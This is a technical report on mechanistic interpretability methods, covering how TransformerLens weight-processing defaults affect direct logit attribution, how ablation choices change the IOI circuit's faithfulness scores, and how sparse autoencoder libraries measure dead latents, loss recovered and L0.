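Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate how much one head or layer contributes to the model's answer, and it relies heavily on the processed weights. The final residual stream is a sum of everything the components wrote to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that LayerNorm becomes a linear operation, apart from its bias, if σ is treated as a constant. The logit difference then splits into one term per component, plus a bias:

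contribution of component c = (c / σ) · (W\*correct − W\*wrong)

Here c is the component's centered output vector, and the W\* terms are the columns of the folded unembedding for the correct and wrong tokens.

Suppose the raw unembedding columns differ by (3, 1, 0) and the last LayerNorm has scales of (1, 4, 1) and no bias. Folding in the scales changes the difference to (3, 4, 0). Head A writes (2, −1, −1), head B writes (−1, 2, −1), and σ for their sum is 1.41.

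| | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded weights | 1.41 | 3.54 | 4.95 |
| Raw weights | 3.54 | −0.71 | 2.83 |

The model's actual logit difference is 4.95. Head B contributes most of it, but with raw weights the head appears to count against the correct answer. The error comes from using raw weights in a script that assumes folded ones. A script that multiplied by γ would get the top row from the same raw weights. Checking whether the contributions add up to 4.95 would catch the error.

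Direct logit attribution also has an error that no loading option removes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which computes all its results on folded and centered weights, notes that folding leaves the division by σ in place. The method uses σ from the complete run, but removing a component would change σ. For example, if the components add up to 12 and σ is 2, the logit difference is 6. A component that supplies 8 of the 12 is assigned 8/2 = 4. If removing it lowers σ to 1, the remaining 4 gives a logit difference of 4/1 = 4. The logit difference has fallen from 6 to 4, so the component's direct effect was 2.

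*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error and found that the attribution differed from the true direct effect by about 50% on average for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. The researchers then removed LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2 by further training, which raised the loss of the largest model by only 0.03. The attribution is exact in these models. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to swapping activations, did not become significantly more accurate, presumably because other parts of the network are also nonlinear.

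The library's earlier technical notes suggest that σ can mostly be treated as a constant, except when a circuit accounts for a good fraction of the residual stream's norm. Given the 50% average error, that seems optimistic for single heads. But the average includes heads that contribute very little, so the error may be smaller for the important ones.

### Which measurements depend on the defaults

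The table leaves out the start token, which can affect every row, and assumes a LayerNorm model without a soft cap.

| Measurement | Weight processing that changes it |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, loss, logit difference | None, apart from rounding |
| Raw logit of one token | Centering the unembedding |
| Norm of the residual stream | Centering the writing weights |
| Direct logit attribution to a logit difference | Folding LayerNorm, if the script doesn't apply the scale itself |
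| Zero ablation of a single head's values | Folding value biases |
| Similarity between neurons' input weights | Folding LayerNorm and centering |
| Input to an SAE on the residual stream | Centering the writing weights |
| Input to an SAE on a head's averaged values | Folding value biases |

The SAE rows matter because people often train an SAE in one program and use it in another. Whether a latent is on depends on w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are the latent's weights and bias. If the SAE was trained on activations whose entries average zero, adding a mean of m to x shifts this number by m times the sum of w's entries. With m = 0.5 and a sum of 2, it rises by 1, which may be enough to switch the latent on. The SAE's explained variance could also change, because training gave it no reason to learn to reconstruct the extra mean.

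For example, the page *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* offers SAEs trained by OpenAI, with sample code that loads GPT-2 using TransformerLens's old defaults. According to the SAELens documentation, its SAEs also work on activations taken straight from other software, where the weights have not been centered. The difference disappears for some SAEs, which subtract the mean from their input, and for RMSNorm models, whose writing weights TransformerLens never centered. The problem is therefore mostly limited to GPT-2 and other older models, but interpretability researchers have used those heavily. There seems to be no published measurement of how much it changes SAE scores.

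### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, made weight processing optional. The old loader, HookedTransformer, used a single implementation so that one script could run on many models. In the announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, Jonah Larson, who became the primary maintainer in February 2026, calls this design beautiful in theory. The single implementation also gave the developers one place to simplify the weights for all users.

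The drawback was that somebody had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and any departure from the original could introduce a bug. Most open models come with code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Larson's predecessor, Bryce Meyer, had already named matching Hugging Face's logits as one of the two main problems with adding models. Meyer mentioned the idea of a general wrapper around the Hugging Face model, which is how version 3.0 works. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the original code and weights and attaches hooks to them, as does nnterp, another interpretability library. TransformerBridge launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0.

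The one-line command that restores the old numbers is `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* sets out who needs it:

| Analysis | Old processing? | The project's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution, or reading off predictions at earlier layers | Yes | Raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions" |
| Norms of the residual stream | Yes | Centering gives the stream a meaningful zero |
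| Circuit analysis with the old hook names | Yes | The old names work only after the call |
| Matching Hugging Face's logits | No | Processing changes the logits |
| Comparing generated text with Hugging Face's | No | Same reason |
| Testing support for a new architecture | Not at first | Raw weights make it easier to locate a bug |

Centering the unembedding shifts the logits, while folding alone leaves them the same up to rounding. The entry on matching logits is slightly imprecise in attributing the shift to folding.

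Larson announced that the old hook names still work and existing notebooks run unchanged, which conflicts with the entry on hook names. The TransformerLens migration guide also shows an old name and its replacement returning the same values. If the old names failed without the extra call, a researcher porting a script would get an error and look for the cause. If they work without it, a script for direct logit attribution can run to the end and print something like the bottom row of the table for heads A and B, with no sign that anything has changed. The guide explains the call, but its summary describes it as optional for scripts that use only the unchanged functions.

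The call overwrites the weights, so the only way to undo it is to reload the model. The documentation warns against running it twice, which is easy to do by mistake in a notebook, where people often rerun cells.

For a while, researchers could keep using the old loader. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 4.0.0 removed it in September 2026. The same paper reports using version 2.16.1 and names the four kinds of weight processing that were on by default, so a reader can reconstruct how the model was loaded. If a paper reports only that it used TransformerLens with default settings, the weights could now be either processed or raw, depending on the version and the loader.

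## Circuit faithfulness scores, 2022 to 2024

Researchers usually score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behavior of the full model. The best-known score is 87%, for a circuit in GPT-2 small. Two later papers examined how much such results depend on the way researchers replace activations and summarize the effects.

### The IOI circuit and its 87%

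*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reported Redwood Research's study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". The researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

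The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, presumably because other words could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. It probably counts a prompt as correct only if the model gives the right name a higher probability than any other token.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name into the prediction. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed. Ablating all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

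To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over "ABC" sentences, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average retains the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name is repeated. The score, called logit difference recovered, is

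100% × mean(ΔF) / mean(ΔM)

Here ΔM is the full model's logit difference on a prompt, ΔF is the same quantity after the ablation, and each mean covers all the prompts. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's average.

A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave their scores close. This held for random sets of heads, but when they searched for bad cases, they found sets that left a gap of 3.09, almost the whole original logit difference. Niels and Iván later showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that the formula for completeness has odd consequences, such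 as that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one.

### Corrupted prompts and metrics

Researchers often use activation patching, the kind of swap made in the Hart and Carroll example, to look for the parts of a circuit. They run the model on a corrupted prompt but replace one component's activation with its activation from a clean prompt. If the model then gives the clean answer, the component probably matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Zhang and Nanda tested how the results depend on the type of corruption and on the metric.

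Researchers can corrupt a prompt by adding strong random noise to the vectors of its key words, or by swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Earlier researchers had used noise on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and concluded that it recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. MLP layers alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

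The experiments on indirect object identification (IOI) first corrupted the second mention of the subject and patched one head at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Corrupting the word with noise and swapping it for another word detected different heads, whichever metric was used, and both methods missed most of the name movers, the heads that write the answer. When the first mention of the subject and the indirect object were corrupted instead, almost every technique found all three name movers.

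Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reached in training. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one duplicate token head look harmful, although it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since swapping gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

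The metric matters because a probability can't fall below zero. After a swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The cutoff for detecting a harmful head was −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so the researchers would have missed it using probability alone. They detected both with the logit difference, which has no such floor. In the factual recall experiments with noise, the choice of metric even changed which part of the subject's name appeared to matter more. The effects at its last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

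Another setting, restoring several neighboring layers at once, came from the earlier work on factual recall. It typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, swapping words rather than adding noise, trying different words to corrupt, and using the logit difference instead of the probability.

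### Six choices and seven papers

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took up the scoring of finished circuits. They identified six choices that define an ablation:

- the parts into which the researcher divides the model, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value: zero, an average, noise, or the activation from another prompt (resample ablation)
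- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at specific ones
- the direction, which is either to damage a clean run or to repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

A node is a component, such as a head, and ablating it changes the input to every later component. An edge is the connection between two components, and a path is a chain of edges. Because the residual stream is a sum, software can change one component's contribution to the input of one later component without changing its contribution to the others.

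Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices in evaluating their results. The table lists each study's settings. ACDC is an algorithm for finding circuits automatically, and the other rows are named after the task studied.

| Study | Parts | Ablated unit | Replacement | Positions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean prompt | All | Repair using the circuit |
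| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean prompt | Specific | Repair using the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node | Average | Specific | Damage the rest |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Docstring | Heads | Node | Clean prompt | All | Repair using the circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Damage the rest |

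Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by patching its clean activations into a corrupted run or by ablating everything outside it. The two tests are not equivalent, because in a patched run the clean signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

Even specialists find it hard to extract such settings from papers. The appendix to the same paper describes the docstring study as damaging everything outside the circuit, which contradicts the table. A blog post about the paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that the sports study used averages, not activations from corrupted prompts. All seven studies would still differ after either correction.

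### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as heads and the connections between them, but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves in place every connection among the 26 heads, including some outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit gave the correct name a much larger margin than the full model did. Since faithfulness means matching the full model, this is a worse result than 87%.

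The other changes also moved the score:

| Change | Effect on logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher, near 150% |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, but the drop was statistically significant only for nodes |
| All token positions instead of specific ones | Lower |
| More ABC prompts in the average | Steadily higher |
| Dividing for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

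The effect of the averaging set is surprising because a larger sample should only make the average more precise. The blog post suggests that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model toward particular wrong answers. These traces average out in a larger set. Averaging over only about four prompts reproduced the published 87%.

The last row is the difference between a ratio of sums and a mean of ratios, as in the two-activation example near the start of this report. A reviewer of the IOI paper raised the point before publication. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Wang and colleagues replied that the order of averaging and dividing makes no difference because averaging is linear, which is a mistake because division isn't linear.

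The mean of ratios seems a poor choice for this task, although the post calls it the more natural metric. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The published formula avoids this problem because it divides only by the average logit difference, 3.56.

Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, and few were close to 100%. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Scores were also systematically higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence than when the indirect object's did. An average can hide such differences. If a circuit scored 187% on half the prompts and −13% on the other half, and the full model's logit difference was the same on all of them, the published formula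 would give 87%. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that this kind of cancellation is a general danger, because researchers who zero or average many nodes in a large network can choose the nodes so that the errors cancel and give almost any result.

Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, had already obtained a lower score with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples activations along separate paths. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts. A version that allowed fewer paths kept 22%. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for explaining the behavior, but that many other paths also matter.

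Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. The docstring circuit, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers had reported that it answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues ablated at the positions specified in the circuit. With edge ablation, the score was much higher when they used average activations than when they used resampled ones.

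The sports circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its score dropped to zero under resample ablation because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and supplied a wrong answer. Mean ablation uses average activations, which don't indicate a particular sport, so a model with everything ablated this way is right about a third of the time by chance. The original study was designed to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find the whole circuit, so the zero doesn't refute it.

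### Circuits with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained model like GPT-2, so these scores can't be checked against it. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what every connection does. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

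In this model, one edge runs from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer. The program uses this edge only to get the position of each token. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another input that has the same positions, so the output stays the same and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the program, so the edge has to be in the circuit. The model therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation.

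The ACDC paper used the zero-ablation circuit as the "ground truth". ACDC and two other algorithms all used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues replaced the ground truth with the resample-ablation circuit. They also changed the other two algorithms to rank edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then achieved perfect recovery on both compiled models tested, meaning that some cutoff separated every correct edge from every incorrect one.

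For two of the algorithms, the improvement could have come from either change. ACDC already worked with edges, so its improvement probably came from the new ground truth. Perfect recovery in these tiny models shows that a mismatch in settings can make a working algorithm look faulty, though it doesn't show that the algorithms would do as well on GPT-2.

Miller and colleagues warn that measuring an algorithm's overlap with a published circuit can mislead in the same way. But David Bau writes in Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that evaluating algorithms against ground-truth circuits has held up reasonably well. The two views are compatible if researchers use the same ablation to define the ground truth and to search for it.

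### Whether one ablation is correct

Miller and colleagues mainly conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have a single best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name next. An average over ABC sentences already contains the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Two papers could therefore report different IOI circuits and both be right.

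In the comments on *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one reader objected that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. For example, zero ablation would be right for asking how to reproduce a behavior from scratch. The reply was that the paper had meant to make this point. The reader also noted that averages over general web text should work as well as zero for that question. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless a paper also specifies which texts the average covers.

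Zhang and Nanda are more willing to call some settings better practice. They prefer the logit difference partly because a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect it, and such a head doesn't help the model choose between them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, go further and argue for one general method, which replaces a component's activation with the constant that hurts the model's performance least. Zero and the average are constants too, so neither can do less damage than the optimal one. They report that the method identifies the components important for factual recall better than earlier work did. But the best constant depends on the prompts used to find it, so a researcher would still have to choose between IOI sentences, ABC sentences and web text.

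Some of the settings have better and worse values. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should use edge ablation to test a circuit specified by edges, and that they should test a circuit specified at certain positions at those positions. An average over four prompts is also hard to defend when more prompts are easy to generate. But neither zero nor an average is simply the better replacement value, because the choice changes what the score measures.

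The choice of ablation method can also reverse a finding. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search for the attention head behind one SAE latent that responds to repeated words in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Setting one head's output to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, and the author drafted a write-up of a circuit with one head and one latent. Replacing the same head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

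### Research decisions and inherited code

Most of the settings that affected the 87% figure were research decisions, not software defaults. Wang and colleagues said they used averages instead of zero because zero is arbitrary and gave noisy results. They also chose the ABC sentences deliberately. According to their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, they had first averaged over the IOI sentences. Ablating the duplicate token heads then had little effect, because the average still contained the information that some name was repeated. Their formula specifies the order of averaging and dividing, although their reply to the reviewer suggests they didn't see it as a choice.

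The small averaging set probably came from the code. The public IOI implementation divides the requested number of prompts among 15 templates, so a request for 100 prompts leaves about seven per template. Miller and colleagues call this an apparent oversight in their blog post. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a different codebase, but Miller and colleagues think the public version likely copied the relevant part.

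The edge-level score of nearly 150% also depends on inherited code. Miller and colleagues computed it with AutoCircuit, a library they released with the paper. According to AutoCircuit's *Ioi official*, the exact list of edges came from the ACDC code, and the token positions came from the developer's reading of the IOI paper. The library also has a head-based version for reproducing the 87%, and a third that leaves out most of the MLP connections because they are probably unimportant. Some of the gap between 87% and 150% could therefore come from how later researchers turned a diagram into a list of edges.

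Edge ablation is harder to program than node ablation and usually takes more computation, which may be one reason earlier researchers tested nodes. AutoCircuit makes edge ablation much faster because, as *How to do patching fast* explains, it can calculate a component's changed input by adding up the outputs of earlier components, without running the model again for every edge. For the IOI circuit, AutoCircuit is written for a model loaded through TransformerLens's old loader, so the loader's defaults can affect the score.

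AutoCircuit offers zero, mean and resample ablation. The default in its *Ablation activations* is resample, which gave the IOI circuit lower scores than mean ablation did. The function that prepares replacement activations for a whole dataset has no default for whether they come from clean or corrupted prompts, and the code stops with an error if a researcher chooses resample ablation without specifying this.

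## What sparse autoencoder libraries log, 2023 to 2025

Researchers have fewer choices of metric when training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than when analyzing circuits, because the SAE software computes the scores during training and sends them to an online dashboard. Researchers use the dashboard to monitor explained variance, dead latents, L0 and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Loss recovered is how much of the language model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations.

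SAELens, dictionary_learning and sparsify are three open-source sparse autoencoder libraries. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) has an example dashboard on its home page. Samuel Marks and others wrote dictionary_learning. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains sparsify, which has few options and roughly follows a recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2024.

### What a default run records

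SAELens code from before version 6 logs metrics to the dashboard every 10 training steps. Every 1,000 steps, it also runs a fuller evaluation on 40,960 tokens (10 batches of 32 texts, with 128 tokens per text). It counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 1,000 steps. The documentation for this setting, `dead_feature_window`, repeats the name without explaining it.

The default run is too short for the default logging settings. It trains on 2 million tokens at 4,096 per step, so it ends after 488 steps, before the first scheduled evaluation. No latent can have been silent for 1,000 steps by then, so the dashboard cannot show any dead latents. This is too little text to train a serious SAE, but a newcomer might well start with such a run.

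In version 6, the developers moved many of the settings into a separate configuration for each type of SAE. The SAELens guide for that version, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, warns that the default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs and recommends copying values from a published SAE's configuration file as a starting point. This is sensible advice, but it can lead people to reuse one researcher's settings for one model when they train SAEs for quite different models. The older code at least stored the library's version number in each configuration, so readers can look up any default that a paper leaves out.

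A default can also depend on how a researcher starts the program. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), version 6.14.2, released on October 10, 2025, made the evaluation function's defaults match those of the command line. Before then, two people could evaluate the same SAE with "default settings" and run different evaluations because one worked in a notebook and the other in a terminal. Another release that day corrected the example notebooks, which read the start-token setting from the wrong place.

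### Dead latents

No finite test can show that a latent never fires, so libraries count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire within a set window. The old SAELens window of 1,000 steps covers about 4.1 million tokens at the default batch size. Both sparsify and the TopK trainer in dictionary_learning use 10 million tokens. Because the SAELens window is measured in steps, cutting the batch size to 1,024 shrinks it to about 1 million tokens. The SAELens guide advises choosing a batch size that keeps the graphics card busy, so the definition of a dead latent can depend on the hardware.

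If a latent fires at random, on average once every 2 million tokens, the chance that it does not fire in a window of W tokens is about e^(−W/2,000,000).

| Window (tokens) | Expected firings | Chance of counting as dead |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4.1 million | 2 | 13% |
| 10 million | 5 | 0.7% |

The same rarely firing latent will usually count as dead under a 1-million-token window and almost always as alive under a 10-million-token one. The window length doesn't determine whether the latent should count as alive, since a latent for a rare chemical compound may be useful even though it hardly ever fires.

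The old SAELens code also counts a latent as dead if its firing frequency is below 10⁻⁸. At the default settings, only a latent that never fires can fall below this threshold. The library measures firing frequency over 2,000 steps, or 8.2 million tokens, so a latent that fires just once has a frequency of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the threshold.

Logged metrics also don't show why a count of dead latents is low, so it is easy to credit the wrong cause. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each. The later layers had no dead latents, and the post gave much of the credit to ghost gradients, a technique that pushes inactive latents toward whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A reader then found that an extra function in the code set negative values to zero before the exponential, so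 the technique wasn't working as intended. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the dead latents had disappeared largely because the new dictionaries were smaller than earlier ones, which had about 50,000 latents. The SAEs were still good, and a corrected version of the technique did reduce dead latents.

Dead latents can also come from the activations themselves. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, reports that 50% to 95% of latents go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. It traces this to a few coordinates that are large on every input. They push the average activation far from zero, and a latent that points away from this average gets a negative input from the start and never fires. The paper measures the problem as

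γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.89 when "dead" meant never reaching the top k latents, and 0.82 when it meant never having a positive input.

The remedy is to subtract the average activation before training. An SAE can learn to do this through its bias, but only very slowly when γ is high. The old SAELens default came close by starting the bias at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that outliers affect less. Someone who starts the bias at zero instead may see many more dead latents and blame the sparsity penalty.

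### Loss recovered

The usual formula for loss recovered is

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

L_clean is the language model's normal loss, and L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. L_ablated is its loss when the activations are replaced with something uninformative, usually zeros. The score is 100% if the reconstructions don't raise the loss at all and 0% if they raise it as much as the ablation does.

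SAELens and dictionary_learning both measure the loss an SAE recovers against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. In many layers, zeros are so damaging that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. If zeros raise the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 8.7 of 9 points, or 96.7%. If the baseline instead uses the average activation and the loss is 7, the SAE recovers 3.7 of 4 points, or 92.5%. The unrecovered share more than doubles, from 3.3% to 7.5%, for the same SAE.

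Orchestra Research's *Saelens*, the instruction file for AI agents described near the start of this report, gives a target of 80% to 95% for this score. In the example with zeros as the baseline, an SAE that scored 80% would raise the loss from 3.0 to 4.8, and one that scored 95% would raise it to 3.45. With the average activation as the baseline, a score of 80% would mean a loss of 3.8, so the same target allows very different increases in loss depending on the baseline.

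Some researchers would rather report the increase in loss directly, but even that needs a comparison to be meaningful. Replacing one layer's activations with the output of Bloom's SAEs raised the loss of GPT-2 small from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. One commenter estimated that an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters, although another pointed out that the two sets of losses used different texts and tokenizers. By that estimate, an SAE with 96.7% of the loss recovered could raise a model's loss as much as shrinking the model to a seventh of its size.

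How much this matters depends on what the SAE is for. In the same discussion, one researcher argued that explaining a narrow task, or monitoring a model for lies, doesn't require a competitive loss on all text. The reply was that almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activations on a narrow enough set of texts, so good performance there is weak evidence that the latents match what the model computes.

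*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an early guide to training SAEs on a one-layer model, ranks its advice by L0 and loss recovered. It puts the number of latents first and reviving dead latents second. It warns that these scores don't necessarily capture how interpretable or useful an SAE is.

### The same SAEs in two codebases

Soon after Bloom released the GPT-2 SAEs, Marks tested two of them with the evaluation code from dictionary_learning. The first attempt gave an explained variance 6 points lower than Bloom's for one SAE and 11 points lower for the other. Marks then switched to OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on, which closed some of the gap. The table compares Bloom's figures with Marks's second attempt.

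| | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.7 | 15 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Explained variance | 98.4% | 95% | 93.1% | 86% |
| Latents alive | 83% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Loss with SAE | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

Only the L0 values agreed. The counts of living latents differed because Marks had looked for firings in a single batch of 8,192 tokens. According to Bloom, many latents in a healthy SAE fire less than once in 1,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens on average has a 44% chance of not firing in a batch of that size.

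The losses were more worrying. Marks thought a bug was equally likely in either codebase. He and Bloom considered padding, the choice of layer, the dataset and the SAE's bias. Bloom thought at one point that the bias explained the losses, but correcting for it helped with only some of Marks's SAEs.

Logan Riggs, another researcher, found that the real cause was text length. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, while Marks had used texts of any length. When Marks cut the texts to 128 tokens, the two codebases gave matching results. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so an SAE trained on only the first 128 positions is likely to fail on later ones. Marks's own SAEs, for Pythia models, didn't have this problem, and commenters thought the likely reason was that Pythia encodes positions differently.

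Both losses were correct, but for inputs of different lengths. Marks was unsure which to publish, because the SAEs did well on the task they were trained for but would quickly go wrong on ordinary text. One suggestion was to report the loss at both lengths. The old SAELens default was 128 tokens, the same as Bloom's setting. The example in the version 6 guide uses 256, and according to the guide, longer texts give better SAEs but slow down training.

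The mean squared error, also on the dashboard, was even harder to compare. Both libraries averaged the squared error over the coordinates of the activation as well as over tokens. Marks pointed out that this makes it smaller than under the usual definition, by a factor of 768 for GPT-2 small and 512 for Marks's Pythia model.

The participants disagreed about how Bloom's training loss depended on the length of the activations. According to one comment that Bloom passed on, the error term grows with the square of the length. Marks understood the code to divide by the variance, which would keep the term from growing at all. A third person quoted a line that divides by a square root, which would make the term grow in proportion to length. These accounts can't all be right about the same code. The scaling determines how strongly training favors sparsity in later layers, where activations are longer.

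Optional normalization changes the squared error too. SAELens can rescale activations so that their average length is the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 32 for 1,024 coordinates. If the original average was 320, every activation shrinks by a factor of 10 and the squared error by a factor of 100. An equivalent SAE would have the same explained variance. Marks concluded that perhaps researchers should report explained variance instead, though that metric also had problems.

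### L0 as a setting

L0 was the only one of the four scores that matched between the two codebases, but for some SAEs it is also a setting. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. In SAELens version 6, k defaults to 100 for both types. Other SAEs have a penalty on active latents, and their L0 depends on the strength of that penalty.

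The SAELens version 6 guide lists TopK as a legacy type, along with the standard SAE, the previous default. It recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. After training, SAELens converts a BatchTopK SAE to the JumpReLU form with a fixed threshold, so that its output for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. The converted SAE's L0 on new text can therefore differ from the k in its configuration.

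Researchers have generally treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off, because more active latents give better reconstruction but fewer are easier to interpret. They therefore plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the method with the higher curve. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong latents.

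Suppose two concepts, A and B, have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They occur together 80% of the time, and each occurs alone 10% of the time. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If its latents are exactly A and B, it has no error when a concept occurs alone, but it misses one concept when both occur, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.8. If it has a latent halfway between A and B, it has no error when both occur and an error of 0.5 when one occurs alone, for an average of 0.1. Training to minimize this error will produce the blended latent, although it represents neither concept.

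Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. In their smallest experiment, there were five concepts, with two active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents mixed concepts together, even though training started from the correct solution. The latent for one concept also included some of any concept that tended to occur with it, and a negative amount of any concept that tended not to.

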